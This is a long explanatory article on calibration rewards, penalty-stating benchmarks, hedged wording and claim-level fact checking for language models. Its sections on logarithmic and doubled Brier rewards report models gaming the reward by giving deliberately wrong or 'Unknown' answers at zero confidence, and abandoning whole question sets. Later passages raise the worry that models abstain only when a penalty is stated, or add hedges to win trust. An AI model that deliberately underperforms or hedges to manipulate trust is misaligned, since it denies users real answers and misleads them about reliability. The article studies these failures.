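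In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers strictly as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth may give partial credit, but "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer with some invented facts.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstains more often and makes far fewer errors, yet o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy.

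### The Brier reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose a reward called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

reward = outcome − (q − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts.

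A correct answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a chance p of being correct, the average reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The stated confidence appears only in the last term, which is zero when q equals p. The model therefore does best by stating its true chance of being right, which earns p² on average. Any other number costs the square of the gap. For B's diagnosis, with p = 0.6, the rewards are:

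| Stated confidence | If right | If wrong | Average | Average under the plain reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.9975 | −0.9025 | 0.2375 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 | 0.6 |
| 25% | 0.4375 | −0.0625 | 0.2375 | 0.6 |

If B's model claims 95% confidence, it scores about a third less than it could have. Claiming 25% lowers the score by the same amount, so the model can't avoid the penalty by giving every claim low confidence.

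Statisticians call this kind of formula a proper scoring rule because a forecaster scores best, on average, by stating its true probability. If the penalty were the unsquared distance between confidence and outcome, it would average 0.48 for a stated 60% and 0.40 for a stated 100%, so B's model would do best by claiming certainty.

The reward still favors accuracy because, with honest confidence, its expected value is p², which rises with p, the chance that the answer is right. If the model can choose between a diagnosis with a 60% chance of being right and one with a 50% chance, the first has an expected reward of 0.36 and the second 0.25. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0.

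However, the incentive to be accurate is weaker on hard questions. Raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03 to the reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. Under the plain reward, either improvement adds 0.10. In theory, this could make a model slower to learn to answer the questions it usually gets wrong.

### Why the logarithmic score can fail

The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule. Its penalty is −ln(q) for a correct answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Unlike the Brier penalty, this penalty has no upper limit. For a wrong answer, it is 3.0 at 95% confidence and 6.9 at 99.9%.

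If a correct answer adds one point, a model that honestly reports its probability p of being correct scores p + p ln(p) + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) on average. At p = 0.5 this is 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence scores 0, because the stated confidence matches the outcome exactly, so the model would score higher by failing on purpose than by trying to answer correctly.

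In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) put the break-even point at about a 65% chance of being correct. B's diagnosis falls below that, so an honest attempt would earn −0.07 on average. The model would score higher by giving an answer it knows is wrong, such as blaming the yellow leaves on the phase of the moon, and reporting no confidence in it.

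To rule out such behaviour, the reward for a correct answer must never be lower than the reward for a wrong one given with the same confidence. The Brier reward meets this condition because a correct answer scores 2q more than a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. But the logarithmic reward at 10% confidence is −1.30 for a correct answer and −0.11 for a wrong one. A larger bonus for correctness would lower the confidence at which the two rewards are equal, but no finite bonus would bring it to zero. The Brier reward has the same problem if the penalty is doubled, since an honest attempt with less than a 50% chance of being correct then scores below 0 on average.

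Damani and colleagues produced this failure in a small prediction game. The model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. It did so almost every time under the logarithmic reward, which gave it perfect calibration but zero accuracy. Under the Brier reward, it made real predictions and got 34.4% right.

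Tan and colleagues found the same behaviour on ordinary question sets. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, with several rewards. One set was a modified version of HotpotQA, whose questions require reasoning from several source texts. The researchers removed two texts at random from each question, which made some questions much harder. The other two sets contain mathematics problems. The table gives the accuracy after training, in percent:

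| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | DeepMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 21.0 | 32.3 | 53.1 | 41.9 |
| With Brier penalty (RLCR) | 63.2 | 20.3 | 31.2 | 51.1 | 39.8 |
| With doubled Brier penalty | 53.0 | 9.6 | 31.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| With logarithmic penalty | 20.2 | 2.0 | 27.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On HotpotQA, the two faulty rewards did the most relative damage on the hard questions, as the theory predicts. The model sometimes replied "Unknown" with zero confidence. On DeepMath it stopped attempting questions altogether, which the theory doesn't require. Even with a doubled penalty, a model should still attempt questions it has a better than even chance of solving, and the easy questions must have included some of these.

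The logarithmic score is still usable at a lower weight. When Tan and colleagues cut its weight to about a fifth, giving up earned a better expected score only on questions the model had almost no chance of answering correctly, and accuracy stayed close to that of the correctness-only model.

### RLCR's results

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions with eight paragraphs each. A third of the questions lacked one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer, and another third lacked both. The model wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and finally its confidence.

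The main measure of success was expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, a program sorts the answers into ten groups by stated confidence, finds each group's gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighting them by group size. An ECE of 0.37 means an average gap of 37 percentage points.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that a model's stated confidence is useful. A model that gets 62% of its answers right and assigns 62% confidence to every answer has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help users tell which answers to trust. The researchers therefore also report the AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a random wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 means that stated confidence distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

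| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Accuracy, unfamiliar tasks | ECE, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Plain reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Plain reward, confidence from a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

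RLCR reduced the ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03. Accuracy was 0.9 points lower than with the plain reward, a difference that chance could easily explain on a test of 1,000 questions. When the training was on mathematics instead, the ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10 and accuracy hardly changed (72.9% and 72.7%).

Most of the improvement on HotpotQA came from lowering confidence on all answers. The model trained with the plain reward gave nearly every answer a confidence of 90% to 100%. A model with RLCR's accuracy that assigned 62% to every answer would have a Brier score of about 0.24, far better than the plain-reward model's 0.37. RLCR's 0.21 is only a little better than that, and its AUROC of 0.69 indicates a modest ability to tell good answers from bad ones.

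RLCR's reward improved calibration much more than its instructions for analysing uncertainty did. The model with the plain reward may have been at a disadvantage in the comparison, because it had never practised stating its confidence. But when Damani and colleagues gave it those instructions, its ECE fell only to 0.34. The RLCR model reached 0.09 without the analysis, and used fewer than half as many tokens as with it.

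The unfamiliar tasks were six other question sets on general knowledge, mathematics, science and common sense. RLCR was better calibrated on them than any of the alternatives, but its ECE of 0.21 was still high. With a gap of that size, B's model would give its diagnosis 81% confidence if it erred toward overconfidence. When the researchers sampled several answers to the same question on these tasks, the RLCR model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers also often added up to more than 100%.

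After training on mathematics, the RLCR model had 50.9% accuracy on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 52.5% for the model trained with the plain reward. Another RLCR version, which was first trained on examples of uncertainty analysis written by a larger model, scored only 43.8%. It often reached the right answer in its reasoning but then gave an arbitrary number as its final answer. Adding a sentence to the prompt that told it not to do this raised its score to 49.8%.

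### Replications and rival rewards

Damani and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA experiment with two other models. The ECE fell from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2 7B and from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B, and neither lost a full point of accuracy on HotpotQA compared with the plain reward.

Tan and colleagues independently tested the Brier reward on Qwen 2.5 3B, Qwen3 4B and a small version of Google's Gemma 4. Accuracy generally stayed close to that of correctness-only training. On BigMath, Qwen 2.5 3B was well calibrated when trained with the Brier reward, while the correctness-only version was the most overconfident. But no model in either paper has more than about 8 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the much larger leading chatbots.

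The Brier penalty treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike, but a doctor may prefer a model that errs on the side of doubt. Tan and colleagues designed a series of rewards that penalize one more than the other, while honest confidence still earns the most on average. In the most cautious of these, an answer given with confidence q earns q if correct and q + ln(1 − q) if wrong. For B's diagnosis, claiming 95% under this rule lowers the average reward by 0.48 compared with reporting honest confidence, and claiming 25% lowers it by 0.10. Under the Brier reward, either claim lowers it by 0.12.

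Models trained with the more cautious rewards generally became less overconfident. However, the most cautious reward reduced accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems from 53.1% to 33.1%, even though in theory a model never gains from a wrong answer under it. A reward can have the right optimum and still make that optimum harder to reach in training.

*Rewarding Doubt*, by Stangel, Bani-Harouni and colleagues (2025), instead trains only the confidence, using a logarithmic score with a capped penalty and no separate reward for a correct answer. Damani and colleagues tested a version of this with the Brier score. When they applied the reward to the whole response, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero. When they applied it only to the analysis and the confidence, accuracy held at 62.0% and the ECE was 0.08, but the AUROC was only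 0.53.

TruthRL, by Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), rewards a correct answer most, abstention less and a wrong answer least. Damani and colleagues tested a similar reward that gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a mistake. The ECE was 0.31, not much better than with the plain reward. But to measure ECE, they told the model never to abstain and asked it to state its confidence instead, which it had not learned to do. The result suggests that learning when to abstain doesn't teach a model to state finer degrees of confidence, but it doesn't show that TruthRL fails to teach a model when to abstain.

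*RL-ARC* (2026) starts from the Brier reward and adds a second confidence, so the model outputs one for its answer and another for its reasoning.

### Announcing the price of an error

A benchmark can discourage bluffing without asking the model to state its confidence as a number. Kalai and colleagues (2025) propose adding a confidence threshold t to each question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error loses t / (1 − t) points.

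This penalty makes the threshold the exact break-even point. Answering pays if p is greater than (1 − p) × t / (1 − t), which simplifies to p greater than t. For B's diagnosis, the choice looks like this:

| Threshold t | Cost of an error | Average score for answering at p = 0.6 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

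(The penalty at t = 0.75 is 3, as the 2026 version of the paper has it. The 2025 version mistakenly gives 2.) If the 95% stated by B's model were its actual confidence, it would answer even at a threshold of 0.9 and lose 3 points on average.

Tan and colleagues show that adding up bets at different confidence thresholds can produce a reward that never gives a model a reason to answer wrongly. A model that states 95% confidence in effect accepts the bet at every threshold up to 0.95. If its true chance of being correct is 60%, it gains on average from the bets below 0.6 and loses on those between 0.6 and 0.95. The Brier reward combines all these bets, with more weight on the low thresholds, and the losses add up to the 0.1225 that B's model forfeits.

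Penalties for wrong answers are familiar from school exams. Kalai and colleagues go further by proposing to add them to existing benchmarks and tell the model what the penalty is. They argue that separate tests for hallucinations (plausible false statements) have little influence if all the prominent leaderboards keep rewarding guessing.

In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues call questions with a stated scoring rule "open rubric" and test how the rule affects a developer's choices. They applied a simple safeguard to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, in which each model answered every question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. On the 4,326 SimpleQA questions, this reduced both errors and accuracy for every model, so a developer judged on accuracy would have a reason to leave it out. Kalai and colleagues report that open rubrics favour adopting the safeguard. With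 the rule stated, GPT-5-mini also becomes more accurate than o4-mini, presumably because it guesses when told that errors carry no penalty.

The proposal works only if models can follow a stated confidence threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested this on Gemma 27B, an open model from Google. Without a stated threshold, the model was as likely to answer as to abstain when its confidence was 38.6%, so it answered many questions on which its confidence was below 50%. When given a threshold, it adjusted its behavior, but it gave its own confidence too little weight and became moderately overcautious.

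### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, deducts points for wrong answers. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it lies between −100 and 100, and abstentions count as zero. A wrong answer loses as many points as a correct answer gains, so answering raises the expected score only above a confidence threshold of 0.5.

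Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the leading models scored only slightly above 0 when the test came out in November 2025. A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored 0.

Scores have risen a lot since then. In October 2026 the company released a harder version without the questions that most models could already answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists these leaders:

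| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 (xhigh), 67% | Claude Opus 5.5, 66% |
| Hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. It measures how often a model answers wrongly when it lacks the correct answer. A lower rate is better.

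Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model, still often gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining. It gets 68% right and has a net score of 46, so it must get about 22% wrong. That leaves about 10% for abstentions and partial answers, and implies a hallucination rate of roughly 69%, the share of questions it didn't get right that it answered wrongly. By the same arithmetic, Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 59% right and 5% wrong, and gives no full answer to more than a third of the questions. It leads on net score because it makes fewer errors, even though it gives fewer correct answers, either because it lacks them or because it abstains more readily.

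Kalai and colleagues had complained that leaderboards ignore such tests, but this one has been added to a prominent ranking. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, Artificial Analysis included a test of how well models recall facts without guessing in version 4.0 of its main Intelligence Index.

### Too much abstention, and how large a penalty

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of research by Kalai and colleagues, points out that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain. A model could avoid all errors by refusing to answer, but each abstention may withhold an answer that would have been right.

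The hallucination rate doesn't count this loss. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis gave the lowest rate, 1%, to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably declined most of the questions. Gemini 4 Argon's 4% may also reflect a lot of caution. It is not among the top three on net score, so it can't have answered much more than half of the questions correctly. With so few errors, it must have abstained or given a partial answer on most of the rest. The published rates don't show how many of those it could have answered correctly.

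The net score does take lost answers into account, but how much they matter depends on the size of the penalty. The next table uses the estimated shares of correct and wrong answers for two of the leaders and assumes that each would behave in the same way whatever an error cost:

| Cost of an error | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 68 |
| 1 | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 45 | 2 |

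Fable would lead if the penalty for an error were less than about half a point. With a penalty of 3 points, it would score barely higher than a model that never answers. But it might abstain more often if it were told the penalty, which is the main argument for stating the rule. Otherwise, the ranking depends partly on how well a model's usual level of caution happens to suit the penalty.

The same difficulty affects training. Damani and colleagues warn that a model rewarded for abstaining may stop attempting hard questions and so never learn to solve them. RLCR partly avoids this because the model must always answer and can express doubt as a low confidence score. But an evasive answer with zero confidence still scores almost as well as an honest attempt at a question the model has a 10% chance of getting right, because the expected reward for that attempt is only 0.01.

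No single penalty is right for every question. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the load limit of a lift. If the owner of the lemon tree would only buy fertiliser because of B's advice, a threshold of 0.5 may be reasonable, and a diagnosis with a 60% chance of being right is worth giving. If she would dig up the tree, 0.9 would be more sensible, and B's model should answer "I don't know" instead. Kalai and colleagues accept that any threshold in a benchmark is somewhat arbitrary, but stating it at least means that the same rules apply to every model.

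A high score on a benchmark that states its scoring rules doesn't show how a model behaves without them. The owner of the lemon tree won't tell the chatbot how many points it would lose for a wrong diagnosis. A model could learn to abstain whenever a prompt mentions a penalty and still guess confidently in ordinary conversation, so these benchmarks need to include some questions that don't state the rules.

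## Does a calibrated number change how the answer reads?

A model can output a well-calibrated confidence number alongside prose that sounds certain. Its internal probabilities, the number it outputs and its wording can each imply a different level of confidence, and a calibration penalty acts only on the number.

Suppose B tells the owner of the lemon tree, "Your tree's roots are waterlogged. This is a classic case." After training with the Brier reward, the model might add "Confidence: 60%" and leave those two sentences unchanged. MIT's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, a news article about this reward, says that the model outputs its confidence score alongside the answer. The reward doesn't depend on wording, so softening those two sentences wouldn't increase it.

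In some studies, the confidence number and the answer come from different responses. For *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), researchers asked for a number from 0 to 100 in a separate request after the model had answered, so the number could not soften the answer's wording.

Models without special training also often give a number that is too high. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, found that current models' confidence exceeds their accuracy on average. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites earlier work in which models reported an average confidence of 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were.

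### What readers take from the wording

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether readers can tell how confident a model is from its prose. Each of the 301 participants read a model's answers to 40 questions, with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right without seeing the model's internal probabilities. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers chose questions from across the range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right.

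In the first part, 122 people read ordinary explanations. They tended to overestimate the models' accuracy and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance:

| Model | Its internal confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The other 179 people read explanations that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure, at three different lengths. The researchers varied the style independently of the model's real confidence, so differences between the groups show the effect of the wording. Readers' confidence rose with each step from unsure to sure.

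People's confidence in the answers also rose with the length of the explanation. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The shortest gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". The long explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.54 against 0.57 for the shortest. This is better evidence than arena votes that length persuades people, because the answer being judged stayed the same.

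Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose tone matches its confidence. They kept only the ratings where the two matched, such as those of unsure explanations given when the model's internal confidence was low. In these ratings, readers' estimates were better calibrated and distinguished better between right and wrong answers. However, nobody in the experiment used such a model, so the result doesn't show how people would respond once they had learned to rely on its tone.

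Matching the tone also did not improve participants' own answers. In the multiple-choice part, they chose an answer after reading the model's, and agreed with it 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They lacked the knowledge to correct the answers they doubted.

Other studies suggest that the form of the warning matters. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) cites a large experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in which first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but", reduced over-reliance on a model's answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that marking uncertainty on individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often, without making them better at finding its errors. Marking it on relations within the answer led them to click fewer links and search the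 web less. A rating of the whole output, which is closest to B's appended "60%", made people less confident in their own final answers.

These results don't establish how the owner would interpret a "60%" that follows two sentences that sound certain. She might rely on the number, the tone, or both.

### Whether current models' wording matches their confidence

To compare wording with internal confidence, researchers have to estimate both. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) sampled 20 more answers to each question and counted how many supported each claim in the original. If 12 of the 20 support B's diagnosis and the other 8 contradict it, the internal confidence for that claim is 0.6. An LLM judge then rated how decisive each claim sounded, from 0 to 1. The judge's ratings correlated at 0.68 with human ratings on 800 longer texts.

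The two estimates give a score for what researchers call faithfulness:

faithfulness = 1 − the average of |decisiveness − internal confidence| over all claims

If B's diagnosis has a decisiveness of 0.95, its faithfulness is 1 − 0.35, or 0.65. Wording that the judge rated at 0.6 would raise the faithfulness to 1.

*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) distinguishes this from ordinary calibration, which compares confidence with the facts. If B's model gave the same wrong diagnosis all 20 times, its internal confidence would be 1, and a completely certain tone would get a perfect score.

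Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on ten sets of questions. They averaged faithfulness over the levels of internal confidence, giving each level equal weight, so that a model could not score well merely by being confident most of the time. These are some of the averages:

| Model | No instruction about uncertainty | Best instruction for each question set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 0.61 |
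| GPT-4o-mini | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.37 | 0.50 |

When models weren't asked to express uncertainty, they often expressed none, and their average decisiveness was close to 1 even when their internal confidence was low. Asking them to do so helped, though the wording hardly mattered. The results in the second column look somewhat better than they should, because the researchers picked the best instruction after seeing the results.

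These models are no longer current, but *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) still reports scores of only 0.5 to 0.7 for the best models. It treats 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence. That is correct for a model that always sounds certain, because the gap between its wording and its confidence averages one half. But if a model sounded half-certain about everything, the gap would average only a quarter. On answers with a single claim, it would score 0.75, higher than any model in the table, even though readers could not tell from its wording which answers it was more confident in.

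A correlation between decisiveness and confidence is harder to inflate this way, because a constant tone doesn't correlate with anything. Liu and colleagues calculated this correlation for each model across the question sets, and it was not statistically significant for 14 of the 16 models.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether methods that calibrate confidence against accuracy improve the wording. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's probabilities by a single factor fitted to known answers, raised faithfulness in 8 of 16 comparisons and lowered it in 5. Two other methods cut it from 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.29. They conclude that such methods can do harm.

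Some of those low scores look like a fault in the measurement. If an answer has one claim and every confidence level counts equally, even the worst possible wording scores 0.25. A score of 0.10 could arise if levels with no answers were counted as zero. The experiment still gives no reason to expect that calibrating a number will improve the prose, but it is weak evidence that calibration makes the prose much worse.

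Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, revised the average to avoid the problem of empty levels. They studied the reasoning that models write out before they answer. To isolate the effect of reasoning training, they compared two small models with versions fine-tuned on reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, a larger model. These are the results on graduate-level questions, with internal confidence estimated from token probabilities and the model's internal states:

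| Model | Decisiveness | Internal confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reasoning | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.53 |

The reasoning versions wrote with more hesitation, self-questioning and self-correction, but their internal confidence did not fall. They may just have copied the teacher model's style. So a model can sound too cautious as easily as too sure, and readers can't learn much from its tone in either case. Users are more likely to read the final answers, which could still sound different from the reasoning.

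Whether a text's decisiveness matches the model's internal confidence also depends on how one estimates that confidence. Across Gani and colleagues' experiments, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with an estimate based on token probabilities, but at only 0.10 with one based on resampling the reasoning steps. The two methods can therefore disagree about whether the same text is well matched.

Liu and colleagues propose prompts that tell a model to reflect on its own certainty and word its answer accordingly. They report faithfulness gains of up to 61%, and people preferred the resulting answers 83% of the time. That preference is a vote, and doesn't show that readers ended up with more accurate beliefs. When Gani and colleagues tried prompts from this work on reasoning models, accuracy improved but faithfulness hardly changed.

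### Training the wording itself

Two methods from 2024 train a model on how its text affects a reader, so the training accounts for an answer's tone as well as any number it states.

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts from it. In training, the model writes a paragraph on a topic. A simulated reader then receives a related question with a known answer and uses the paragraph to assign probabilities to the possible answers. The model's reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the true answer.

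In the lemon tree example, suppose there are only two possible causes and B's diagnosis has a 60% chance of being right. The reader's belief in the second row is invented:

| B's text | Reader's belief in the diagnosis | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Certain prose, "95%" | 95% | −1.23 |
| Certain prose, "60%" | 80% | −0.78 |
| Cautious prose, "60%" | 60% | −0.67 |

If prose that sounds certain raises the reader's confidence above 60%, the model loses reward even though its number is correct. The Brier reward would treat the last two rows the same.

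The logarithmic score can encourage a model to fail deliberately when it rates its own answer, but not in this setting. If B gave an obviously wrong cause, such as the phase of the moon, and reported no confidence in it, the reader would still know nothing about the true cause, so the reward would be low.

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B in two stages. They first sampled many paragraphs on each topic and had a larger model summarise them, giving each claim a confidence based on how often it appeared across the paragraphs. They trained Llama to imitate these summaries, then trained it on the reader-based reward. On trivia questions, both human and simulated readers made much better calibrated forecasts from its text than from that of a version trained only for factual accuracy, with accuracy at least as good. The gains carried over to science questions and biographies, but those tests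 used only simulated readers.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' method, LACIE, uses a simpler reader, a listener model that only accepts or rejects an answer. A speaker model answered 10,000 trivia questions ten times each. The listener judged each response with the answer itself blanked out, so it had to rely on the phrasing. The researchers then paired the responses and trained the speaker to prefer the better one in each pair. Right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected tied for the top rank, followed by right answers that it rejected and then wrong answers that it accepted.

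Human listeners tested the result in a trivia game, in which they accepted or rejected answers from a "teammate". The analysis leaves out questions they could answer themselves:

| Mistral 7B | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32 of 79 responses | 31 | 6 |
| After LACIE | 17 of 78 responses | 30 | 7 |

The five listeners accepted 47% fewer wrong answers and almost as many right ones. With so few listeners, the result may not hold for people in general.

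The trained model hedged and abstained more often when it was wrong, and when it was right it added more detail and sometimes sounded more authoritative, even rude. LACIE therefore keeps some of the cues that make B persuasive but ties them more closely to correctness. On a separate test of common misconceptions, the share of truthful answers rose from 27% to 55%, while the share of informative answers fell from 99% to 90%.

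Because LACIE's listener only answers yes or no, LACIE is less likely than Band and colleagues' method to teach a model fine degrees of confidence. A reader who is 70% sure of B's diagnosis and one who is 95% sure may both accept it, and LACIE would treat both cases the same way.

More recent methods usually choose words to fit an estimate of the model's confidence. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) matches internal confidence to hedging phrases, using a meta-analysis of the probabilities people associate with 35 expressions, from "impossible" to "definite". *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) adjusts the wording after the model has answered, and reports better results than prompting. According to the paper, the wording can be no better than the confidence estimate behind it, and the best estimate requires sampling several answers, which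 takes a lot of compute.

### Limits of calibrated confidence

Calibration describes many answers together, so it doesn't show whether any one of them is correct. It can also hide overconfidence about a whole group of questions. The model might be right about 80% of houseplants and 40% of citrus trees, and so be calibrated overall but overconfident about citrus trees. Developers can test for this by measuring calibration separately for each group, but only for groups they think of.

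Band and colleagues reply that calibrated forecasts are still useful for decisions. Suppose repotting costs $15 and saves a $50 tree if the diagnosis is right. At the calibrated 60%, repotting gains the owner $15 on average. At the inflated 95%, she would expect to gain $32.50. Over many such decisions, only the calibrated number gives her a correct estimate of her gain.

A model can also be well calibrated but inaccurate. Band and colleagues' small model had a calibration error comparable to GPT-4's but got far fewer facts right. Reporting accuracy alongside calibration error shows the difference, as does a proper scoring rule, because it gives a higher score to a model that can separate likely claims from unlikely ones.

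Questions of value, such as whether a sickly tree is worth keeping in a small flat, have no answer key, so neither the Brier reward nor the reader-based one can be computed. Band and colleagues removed subjective claims from the biographies before scoring them. Some of the facts behind a value judgement can still be scored, such as the tree's chance of recovery. Faithfulness can also be scored without an answer key, because it compares the wording only with the model's other answers. A high score would mean that the model sounds as firm as its opinion is consistent, though the opinion may still be poor.

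Finally, hedging can itself become a persuasive cue, since adding "I may be wrong" takes as little effort as adding bold text. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments in which reliable expressions of uncertainty raised both trust and accuracy. Unreliable hedges might earn the same trust if readers can't tell the difference. The reduced checking in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* makes this a reasonable worry, though that experiment tested markings on the text rather than hedging phrases.

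The reader-based reward is a partial answer, because it penalises hedging every claim equally. Suppose half of B's claims are 95% likely to be true and the other half 25%. If the text leaves readers 60% sure of every claim, the average reward is −0.67. If it conveys the two levels correctly, the average is −0.38. But the reward works only for claims that someone has turned into a question with a known answer, and a model could still add modest phrases everywhere else to win trust.

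## How does claim-level fact checking score a text?

In its simplest form, claim-level fact checking scores a text by the percentage of its claims that are true. In the lemon tree example, A scores 100%, with four true claims out of four, and B scores 70%, with seven out of ten. This method doesn't require votes or a stated confidence.

### From text to score

Suppose B has this sentence in bold under the heading "Watering": "Lemon trees are evergreen, but they need water every day."

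A language model first splits the text into atomic claims, short statements that each contain one piece of information, such as "Lemon trees are evergreen" and "They need water every day." Because "they" is unclear out of context, the system rewrites the second claim as "Lemon trees need water every day," a step called decontextualisation. The system then searches an encyclopedia or the web for evidence on each claim. Another model, the verifier, labels each claim as supported or unsupported by that evidence. Here it should label the first claim supported and the second unsupported. Finally, a formula combines the verdicts into a score. The simplest is factual precision, the share of checked claims that the evidence supports.

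The verifier receives no information about the heading, the bold type, the sentence's position in the answer or how sure the rest of the answer sounded. It would have received the same words if A had made the claim in the middle of a plain paragraph. The method therefore controls for style without a regression like Arena's.

Some style can still affect the extracted claims, because the model that splits the text works from the original layout. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a list item that reads "Investing in renewable energy sources". It could be advice, which nobody can check, or a report of what a company has done. The line that introduces the list would show which is meant, but a system that processes only a few sentences at a time may miss it.

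### Four versions of the method

| Method | Which claims it checks | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore (2023) | Everything in the text | Wikipedia | Factual precision |
| SAFE (2024) | Everything judged relevant | Search snippets, several searches per claim | Precision and a target number of facts |
| VeriScore (2024) | Only verifiable claims | Search snippets, one search per claim | As SAFE, with the target set for each type of text |
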